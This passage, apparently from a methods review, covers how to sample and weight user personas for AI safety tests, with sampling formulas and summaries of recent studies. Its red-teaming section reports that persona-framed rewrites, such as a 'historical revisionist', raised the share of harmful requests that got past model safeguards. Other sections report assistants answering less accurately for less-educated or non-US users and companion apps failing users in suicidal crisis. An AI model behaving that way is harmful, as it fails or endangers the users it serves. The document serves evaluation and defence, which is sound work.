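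A user's description can also affect ordinary factual answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put short user biographies before all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science questions. According to the summary in *Safer for Whom?* (2026), the three models tested, all from before 2025, were less accurate and truthful when the biography described a user with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. This is a much stronger test than MTPA's because it uses the whole TruthfulQA benchmark and the biographies clearly describe the user.

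An assistant that gives every persona the same answer shows no persona effect, but it can still fail some users. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has judges rate the potential harm of a reply both with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances. Its scale treats advising someone with no income to take on major debt as almost certain to harm them, although the same advice might suit a wealthy investor.

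### From invented personas to survey respondents

No published study appears to have measured a model's safety failures across a weighted sample of survey personas. MTPA uses survey personas but does not weight them or include harmful requests. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) draws its simulated population from US census totals, but it compares that population's attitudes and behaviour with those of real people and does not test an assistant's safety. It is therefore a matter of judgement how far the results above apply to survey respondents.

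For models told to be someone, the effect sizes probably don't carry over well to personas built from survey data. Extreme descriptions led to changes of 20 points or more, while Chen and colleagues' benign ones changed the rate of risky actions by at most 6 points. The studies used different tests, so this is only a rough comparison. But a survey respondent who describes herself as somewhat adventurous is surely closer to the benign descriptions. Her persona also contains other facts, such as her age and church attendance, which may dilute the effect of any one trait. Fitz and colleagues tested only the strongest wording and a neutral one, so their results can't show how quickly the effect shrinks between the two.

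The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over, because the four models in *Persona Non Grata* ranked the personas similarly. A researcher could test this by giving an agent personas with each possible answer to the European Social Survey's item on adventure and risk, then checking whether risky actions rise steadily or only at the extreme.

Average failure rates from an invented set of personas should not be applied to the population, because such a set contains far too many extreme people. Suppose an assistant fails in 30% of conversations with highly manipulative users, who make up 1% of the population, and in 5% of conversations with everyone else. Across the population, it fails in 5.25% of conversations. With a set of 25 personas that includes four manipulative ones, the same assistant would fail in 9%. Such a set is still useful for discovering that the assistant fails much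 more often with manipulative users.

Guo and colleagues' results probably apply more directly to survey personas, because the users in their study were ordinary people with jobs and hobbies, even if the histories were partly synthetic. But the assistants in that study retrieved the memories most relevant to each request, whereas a survey persona is usually a fixed list of facts. If intent legitimation depends on a match between the request and the user's life, a fixed list should have less effect on average but a large effect in a few cases, such as when someone whose record mentions money trouble asks about fraud.

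### Stereotypes in the model or risks from people

When a model is told to be someone, these experiments largely measure what it associates with words like "disagreeable" or "Muslim", not how disagreeable people or Muslims behave. No human took part in the personality experiments, and other work shows that models rely on stereotypes when portraying groups. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), five models wrote self-descriptions for personas from different groups. Those for Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas were less varied and used more of the words that mark someone as a member of a group. Up to 10.5% of the Hispanic personas' texts were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups. If a Hispanic persona fails a safety test more often, that is not evidence that Hispanic people are more dangerous.

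The objection is weaker when a company deploys an agent with a persona. If an agent with a risk-tolerant persona leaks patient records, the harm to the patients is the same whether or not risk-tolerant people would have leaked them.

This objection is weakest against results about users. An assistant that gives a worse answer because of a stereotype has harmed a real person, and the test is meant to detect that stereotyping. Survey personas state group membership outright, but few users do, so it remains uncertain how the assistant learns who the user is. *Safer for Whom?* reviews research in which names and explicit labels produced biases of different sizes and even opposite directions, and in which African American English triggered negative judgements without any mention of race. An assistant could therefore pass a test with stated labels and still treat people differently because of how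 they write.

The same objection applies when a model also writes the user's messages. The manipulative users in *The Company You Keep* were generated by Claude and edited by researchers, and a real manipulative person might never ask for approval. Checking this would require messages from people who have filled in the same questionnaire. Until then, an evaluator can at least separate the two sources of error by keeping the request fixed and changing one attribute of the user at a time, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend. Any difference in the replies then comes from the assistant.

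## How to sample personas for a safety test

The choice of personas for a safety test depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. To estimate how often an assistant harms its users, the evaluator needs personas in the same proportions as those users, or weights that restore the proportions. To compare groups, the evaluator needs enough personas from each, including rare ones. If the evaluator only wants to know whether a failure can happen, proportions hardly matter, and it makes sense to sample the personas most likely to produce it.

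| Question | Design | Which personas | What the raw result cannot give |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does harm occur? | Proportional | A random draw from the users | Reliable rates for rare groups |
| Do some groups fare worse? | Stratified | A chosen number from each group | An overall rate, until someone reweights it |
| Where in the range of users do failures occur? | Coverage-seeking | People spread evenly over the range, common or not | Any rate in the population |
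| Can anyone make the assistant fail? | Failure-seeking | Whoever a search finds most likely to cause a failure | Any rate, or proof of safety |

### How many random draws it takes

If a share $p$ of people has a trait, the chance that $n$ random draws include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 0.1% of people have a trait, a test with 1,000 random personas has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. Having a 95% chance of including at least one person with the trait takes 2,995 random draws.

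An assistant rarely fails every time, so testing it with only one persona who has a rare trait is not enough. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people have the trait, and the assistant fails in 10% of conversations with them. An evaluator who draws personas at random needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one of these failures, while one who picks only personas with the trait needs 29.

By the same formula, if $n$ randomly drawn personas produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A thousand conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, that rare failures of language models in general matter at the scale of deployment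 and that plain random sampling is a very inefficient way to estimate them.

### Stratified sampling and reweighting

Suppose 1% of users have a risky trait, the assistant fails 10% of the time with them, and it fails 0.1% of the time with everyone else. The overall failure rate is

$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% = 0.199\%.$$

The evaluator can afford 1,000 personas with one conversation each. Stratified sampling lets the evaluator choose how many of them have the trait. If group $h$ makes up a share $W_h$ of users and the assistant fails with a share $\hat p_h$ of that group's $n_h$ personas, the overall estimate and its standard error are

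$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat p) = \sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

The table gives the standard errors for three ways of dividing the personas, in percentage points.

| With the trait / without it | Risky group | Everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 990 (proportional) | 9.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 87 / 913 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 500 / 500 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

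An even split makes the estimate for the risky group seven times as precise as a proportional sample would, with almost no loss of precision in the overall estimate. With only ten risky personas, the evaluator has a 35% chance of seeing no failures among them and concluding that the group is safe.

The middle row gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate. It follows a rule from survey statistics that sets each $n_h$ in proportion to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, so a group gets more personas if it is large or its outcomes vary a lot. The rule requires rough estimates of the failure rates, which a small pilot can provide.

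Reweighting is essential because half of the personas in the even split have the trait. Without reweighting, the measured failure rate is 5.05%, about 25 times the true rate.

None of these designs measures the overall rate well with 1,000 personas, since a standard error of 0.14 percentage points is large next to a rate of 0.199%. In the even split, the 500 ordinary personas have a 61% chance of producing no failures. The overall estimate is then near 0.1%, but a single failure among them would raise it to about 0.3%. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 percentage points would take about 50,000 random personas, or about 29,000 with the best split.

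Comparing groups can also require many personas. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant fails 4% of one group and 2% of another, an evaluator needs about 1,140 personas from each. If the first group makes up 5% of users, a proportional sample would need about 23,000 personas to include that many from the group.

### Many conversations with few people

Survey records set a limit on these designs. A survey of 2,000 people contains about 20 with a trait that 1% of people have, and an evaluator who wants 500 risky personas would have to use each record 25 times. Repeated conversations with one persona tend to end the same way, so they carry less information than conversations with different people. If each of $m$ personas has $k$ conversations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same persona, the effective number of independent conversations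 is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 people, 25 conversations each and a correlation of 0.5 between conversations from the same person, the 500 conversations give about as much information as 38 independent ones. The standard error for the risky group is then 4.8 points instead of 1.3. Adding more conversations per person barely helps, because the effective number of conversations can never exceed $m/\rho$, which is 40 here. Pooling several surveys, or several years of one survey, adds real people and is usually a better use of effort.

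Repeating conversations with the same persona measures how much the assistant's behaviour varies with the same user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) ran ten conversations for each combination of persona, platform and stage of a suicidal crisis. On the companion apps, between 30% and 100% of the conversations in each combination contained at least five red flags. This is strong evidence that the apps often fail with these personas, but it does not show what share of the apps' vulnerable users would have such a conversation, because the test had only a handful of invented users.

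Some failures are so rare, even for a single persona, that measuring them by repeating the test takes too long. Liu and colleagues' method generates many replies in parallel and regularly shifts computing time to the partial replies that seem to be heading for the failure, using weights to correct the estimate for this selection. This reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability of failure for one prompt, but it doesn't measure how many users would send that prompt.

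### Users are not the general population

Survey weights make a sample represent all adults, including the many who never talk to a chatbot. In February 2026, 49% of US adults used one, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Users are also younger than adults overall. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over.

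An evaluator can adjust for this by multiplying each respondent's survey weight $w_i$ by two further numbers:

$$w_i^{\text{test}} = w_i \times u_i \times c_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the probability that someone like this respondent uses the assistant and $c_i$ is how many conversations such a user has. Carol, at 61, would get a $u_i$ of 0.28 for ChatGPT, so she would count about half as much as a 30-year-old with the same survey weight. This adjustment assumes that Carol's age group contains the same kinds of people among users and non-users. That is doubtful for traits such as loneliness, which might itself lead people to a chatbot. Adults' answers also reveal nothing about the teenagers who use the product.

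The formula should include the factor $c_i$ if the evaluator wants the share of conversations that go wrong, but not if the evaluator wants an average that counts every user equally. The difference can be large. Among users in Pew's survey, 8% said they used chatbots almost constantly, 25% several times a day, 16% roughly daily, 20% a few times a week, and 31% less often. Pew did not count conversations, but if these answers meant 20, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 conversations a day, the 8% who use chatbots almost constantly would have 55% of all conversations, and the 31% who use them least would have about 1%.

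These adjustments can change a safety estimate more than the choice of sampling design. In the earlier example, suppose that 1% of *adults* have the risky trait, 70% of them use chatbots, and they talk to chatbots three times as much as other users. People with the trait then make up 1.4% of users and account for 4.2% of conversations. The failure rate per conversation rises from 0.199% to 0.51%, although the assistant's behaviour has not changed.

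The sample should also reflect what people use an assistant for. In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users had asked for medical advice, 20% had looked for emotional support or advice, and 8% had used a chatbot for companionship. A test of whether an assistant encourages emotional dependence should probably sample from the last two groups rather than from all chatbot users. A company can estimate both use and purpose from its own logs, but an outside evaluator usually has to rely on surveys like Pew's.

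### Covering the range of users

If the aim is to find out where an assistant fails, testing more than a few common personas adds little. The simplest alternative is to list the traits that matter and test every combination. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) does this with five psychiatric vulnerabilities and six intents, such as seeking approval for a risky decision or growing close to the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting simulated users talks to nine chatbots. This design can show which combinations are dangerous and which chatbots handle them better. However, an average over the 30 users doesn't estimate the average for the population, because it counts rare and common combinations equally. The users are also only a model's approximations of clinical cases.

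Listing combinations of traits by hand becomes impractical as traits are added. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) use a program to generate varied personas. They argue that matching a population's proportions gives a false sense of robustness, because rare users with extreme behaviour cause many of the worst failures, yet a sample can match the population closely without them.

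Their generator takes a short description of a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three traits to vary. It first decides where each persona should lie on those traits, then writes out the details. The researchers developed the generator's code with AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Each version produced 25 personas per questionnaire, and a model answered the questionnaire as each persona. The researchers then scored how widely the answers spread using six measures, including the share of the possible range that the answers covered and the size of the largest empty region.

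After 500 rounds, personas from the best generator covered 82% of the range on ten new questionnaires. Personas from Nemotron, a collection based on US demographic statistics, covered 73%, and those from a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved for diversity covered 65%. In a more demanding test, Paglieri and colleagues compared the answers of 100 personas from each method with those of 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire. The evolved personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and 98 of the 100 fell within it. Nemotron's personas covered 51.5%.

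This is progress on the narrow spread that makes simulated populations miss extreme people, but more than a third of the human range was still missing. The human participants came from a website that offers free personality tests, so they are not a representative sample of any population. The result also covers only questionnaire answers, and a persona that chooses "strongly disagree" may still be polite in conversation. Paglieri and colleagues found some evidence against this worry when they had personas respond to a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car. The baseline personas stayed calm and cooperative, while some of the evolved ones became openly frustrated.

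The paper also points out that personas covering the whole range can later be resampled to match any population. This works in principle, but it requires human data on how common each kind of person is, and very few personas can end up with most of the weight. Suppose five of 25 personas describe ordinary people who make up 90% of users, and the other 20 describe the remaining 10%. After weighting, an estimate from all 25 is only about as precise as one from six equally weighted personas. A coverage set is good for finding failures, but a separate sample should then be used to measure how often they occur.

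### A very large synthetic population

*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and aims to cover the whole population. It describes a collection of 8.3 billion personas with up to 1,290 attributes each, and a system that uses chosen personas to answer surveys, talk to chatbots, or use websites and apps. The team has published about a million of the personas.

Software generated most of the full collection by drawing attributes one at a time, with each draw depending on the earlier ones. For example, it drew English proficiency after first language and region. Fixed rules removed impossible combinations, such as a native English speaker with no English, but left unlikely ones in. This keeps rare kinds of people in the collection better than always picking the most plausible value. However, Li and colleagues connected two attributes only where some source reports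 how they are related. If no source links gambling to loneliness, lonely gamblers will appear only as often as chance and the attributes' shared causes produce them.

The one million published personas are less representative than their number suggests. Wikipedia biographies supplied 32% of them, a survey of software developers 11%, and the General Social Survey 6%. Li and colleagues chose the 400,000 synthetic personas so that the whole set comes close to world figures on age, region, gender, and urban or rural residence. The set may still be unrepresentative in other respects, such as income or mental health, and Li and colleagues state that a group of these personas is not a probability sample.

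MatrAIx's sample documentation is its most useful part for safety testing. For each study, it stores the filters, the strata and their sizes, the weights, the random seed and the identity of every persona selected. It also records the requested sample separately from the one that ran, and keeps failed runs in the count. Another evaluator can therefore draw the same personas again after the assistant changes. This makes comparisons between two versions of a product much more trustworthy than comparisons between a persona set and the public.

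The paper's results show why a good sampling design is not enough. On one product page, the share of simulated users who chose a paid plan ranged from 23.2% to 93.9%, depending on which of three models played the same personas. With about 1,000 personas per model, random error accounts for about three points at most, so the choice of model mattered far more than who was in the sample. In another test, simulated users told to be impolite while operating an app were polite in all five attempts, so a sample with the right number of hostile people can still produce no hostile messages.

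Li and colleagues warn that in any test with simulated users, a model that plays both the user and the assistant may favor its own answers. The evaluator can't distinguish this bias from good service, so they recommend repeating important tests with a different model as the user. They have not yet run an experiment to measure the size of this effect.

### Varying how people write

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) offers a way to test whether an assistant treats people differently because of how they write, although its profiles were built to produce training data. The 743,010 invented profiles record age, education and occupation, along with habits such as skipping capitals, mixing languages or making typing errors. A model rewrites an existing message in a profile's style while keeping the request the same.

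A safety evaluator could rewrite one risky request in hundreds of styles and check whether the assistant refuses some writers more readily than others. This is a cleaner comparison than letting a model invent each persona's message, because then the request changes along with the person. However, in a strict check, only about three in four rewritten turns kept exactly the same request, and model judges rated 67% of the rewrites as adopting the profile's style. The evaluator should discard rewrites that add or drop content before comparing groups. Otherwise, a difference in refusals may come from the request rather than the style.

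Evaluators cannot use the collection to estimate a failure rate for real users. Doan and colleagues drew occupations without regard to region because their models otherwise made Swiss personas watchmakers and software engineers. This avoids the stereotype but also removes real differences between regions. They also left out anyone under 18. An evaluator who wants population figures could instead attach the collection's writing styles to survey personas, but would need evidence about which kinds of people write in each style.

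### Searching for failures

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Automated red-teaming starts from a list of harmful requests and has a model rewrite them until the system under test produces a harmful response. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) adds a persona to each rewrite. It compares nine versions of the method, using up to 150 starting requests and six target models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average results for the baseline and the six versions that added personas to it.

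| Persona behind the rewritten request | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.3% |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% |
| Political strategist | about 21% |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% |
| Expert attackers invented for each request | 22.3% |
| Everyday users invented for each request | 16.0% |

Personas with an attacker's expertise clearly raised the success rate. Everyday users made almost no difference to it, but the invented everyday users produced the most varied requests of any version. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported gains of up to 144%, and even its everyday personas did slightly better than the baseline. Those results came from GPT-4o alone, so the broader test is the better guide.

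Deng and colleagues suggest that stated motives make attacks succeed, while details of everyday life make the attacks varied. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on few personas, and the expert personas differed from the others in skill as well as motive.

The success rates are shares of attempted attacks, not estimates of how often a real person would get harmful help. An evaluator can't reweight them to get that estimate, because nobody knows how likely a real user is to send each rewritten request. A failed search is weak evidence of safety, since a better search might succeed. The method does provide a list of requests that got past the model's safeguards, which developers can use to fix those failures and test again.

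A search can yield a rate if the evaluator controls the probabilities. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws personas from a distribution $q$ that favours likely failures, and then corrects for it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if persona $x_i$ led to a failure and 0 if not, and $p(x_i)$ is how common such a person is among users. The even split above is a simple case. It draws the risky group 50 times too often, so each of its failures counts for one fiftieth.

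The method becomes unreliable if $q$ almost never produces some kinds of people who are common in reality, because a single failure among them then gets an enormous weight. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) limits this by mixing in draws from the original distribution. If a tenth of all draws come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10. A harder problem to fix is that reweighting can only use failures that the sampling produced, so a kind of failure that never came up contributes nothing, as *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out about a related method. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines the method with strata, which protects the estimate when the guess about where failures lie is poor. This seems the safest choice for personas, because an evaluator's guesses about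 who is dangerous are likely to be poor.

### Groups as attackers

Those guesses can also be unfair. If a test makes its attackers young men from one religious minority, its results will look like evidence about that minority. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, warns that simulated users may reinforce harmful stereotypes instead of showing people's complexity, and that the risk grows when a persona belongs to several groups. One of the practitioners who tried PersonaTeaming noticed that most of the generated messages read like an outsider's idea of the group.

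Deng and colleagues answer that a persona's identity is part of the test condition, not part of the threat. In their view, the test measures whether an assistant's safeguards hold equally well for a rural retiree and for someone writing in a second language, and any difference is a defect in the assistant. They recommend describing a persona's situation, such as working night shifts or caring for a parent, rather than what a group is supposedly like. They also want evaluators to report the personas that did not elicit harm, so that readers see how the assistant treats a population rather than a ranking of dangerous identities.

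*SIM-UT* (2026) simulates users of a diabetes chatbot in Kenya, including a gig worker with an irregular schedule, an employee who depends on a canteen with few options, and a mother with limited access to a clinic. The researchers based these personas on real users' conversations, and local experts who run the chatbot checked how the personas write. Each detail gives the simulated user a reason to ask for something, unlike a label such as "Kenyan woman, 34".

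Describing personas by situation instead of group label solves only part of the problem, because a situation can stand in for a group, as "single mother on benefits" does in many countries. An evaluator who removes every group label also can't test whether the assistant responds to labels. A better solution is to give the same harmful request to personas from every group, equally often, so that no group appears as the typical attacker. The real rates at which groups have a risky trait belong only in the weights, and only if a good survey has measured them.

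### A procedure

An evaluator with access to survey microdata could proceed as follows.

1. **Define the target population.** State the product, country, ages and period, and whether the result will be a rate per user or per conversation. Decide on the kind of harm too, since "users who ask for emotional support" is a different population from "users".
2. **Choose the strata.** Use traits for which there is a reason to expect different failure rates, and which the survey measured in the respondents themselves. Before drawing personas, remove careless respondents from the rare strata, where they can outnumber the people who really have the trait.
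3. **Run a pilot, then set the numbers.** A few dozen conversations per stratum give rough failure rates for the formulas above. Take new people before adding repeat conversations, and write down the sizes before the main test starts.
4. **Compute the weights.** Combine the survey weight, the probability of using the product, the amount of use, and the correction for oversampling. If a few personas carry most of the total weight, merge strata or collect more records.
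5. **Search separately.** Use coverage sets and red-teaming to look for failures that nobody expected. Keep these results out of the overall rate. If they reveal a new risky group, add it as a stratum in the next round.
6. **Have people check the results.** Most tests use a model to judge the replies, and with rare failures its mistakes can swamp the real ones. Take 10,000 random conversations at the failure rate of 0.199%. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good replies will report about 18 real failures and 100 false alarms. People should therefore read every flagged conversation, along with a random selection of the others.

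The simulated users also need to be checked against real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants on conversations with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. An assistant trained with a model that only role-played a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. One trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. In a separate benchmark, adding personas to the role-playing model helped but did not close the gap with the simulator trained on real messages. The study measured preferences, not safety, but it suggests that a carefully drawn sample of personas will not make up for simulated users who don't behave like real people.

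Li and colleagues propose checking simulated messages directly against real ones from chat logs, though they have not yet done so. The evaluator would compare features such as length, how much users leave unsaid, and how often they correct the assistant or give up. If a simple classifier can easily tell the two apart, the failure rates need a warning. Logs from users in a crisis are scarce and sensitive, so for these users the evaluator may have to rely on clinicians. But *VERA-MH* notes that clinicians mostly know conversations from therapy, where people talk less directly than they do to a chatbot.

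The published report should let a reader recompute the main number. Besides the general checklist for persona studies, it needs:

- the target population, and the source and date of the figures on who uses the product
- for each stratum, its share of users, the number of different people, the number of conversations and the number of failures
- the weighted rate with its margin of error, and the unweighted rate labelled as such
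- the models that played the users and judged the replies, with results from at least one other model as the user
- the groups in which no failures occurred, with the highest failure rate that the sample size cannot rule out
- runs that crashed or in which the simulated user refused to play its part

Refusals by the model playing the persona are easy to overlook. If the model refuses to play a suicidal or violent user in a third of the attempts, and the evaluator drops those runs, the sample underrepresents the riskiest people, just as a survey underrepresents people who tend not to respond.
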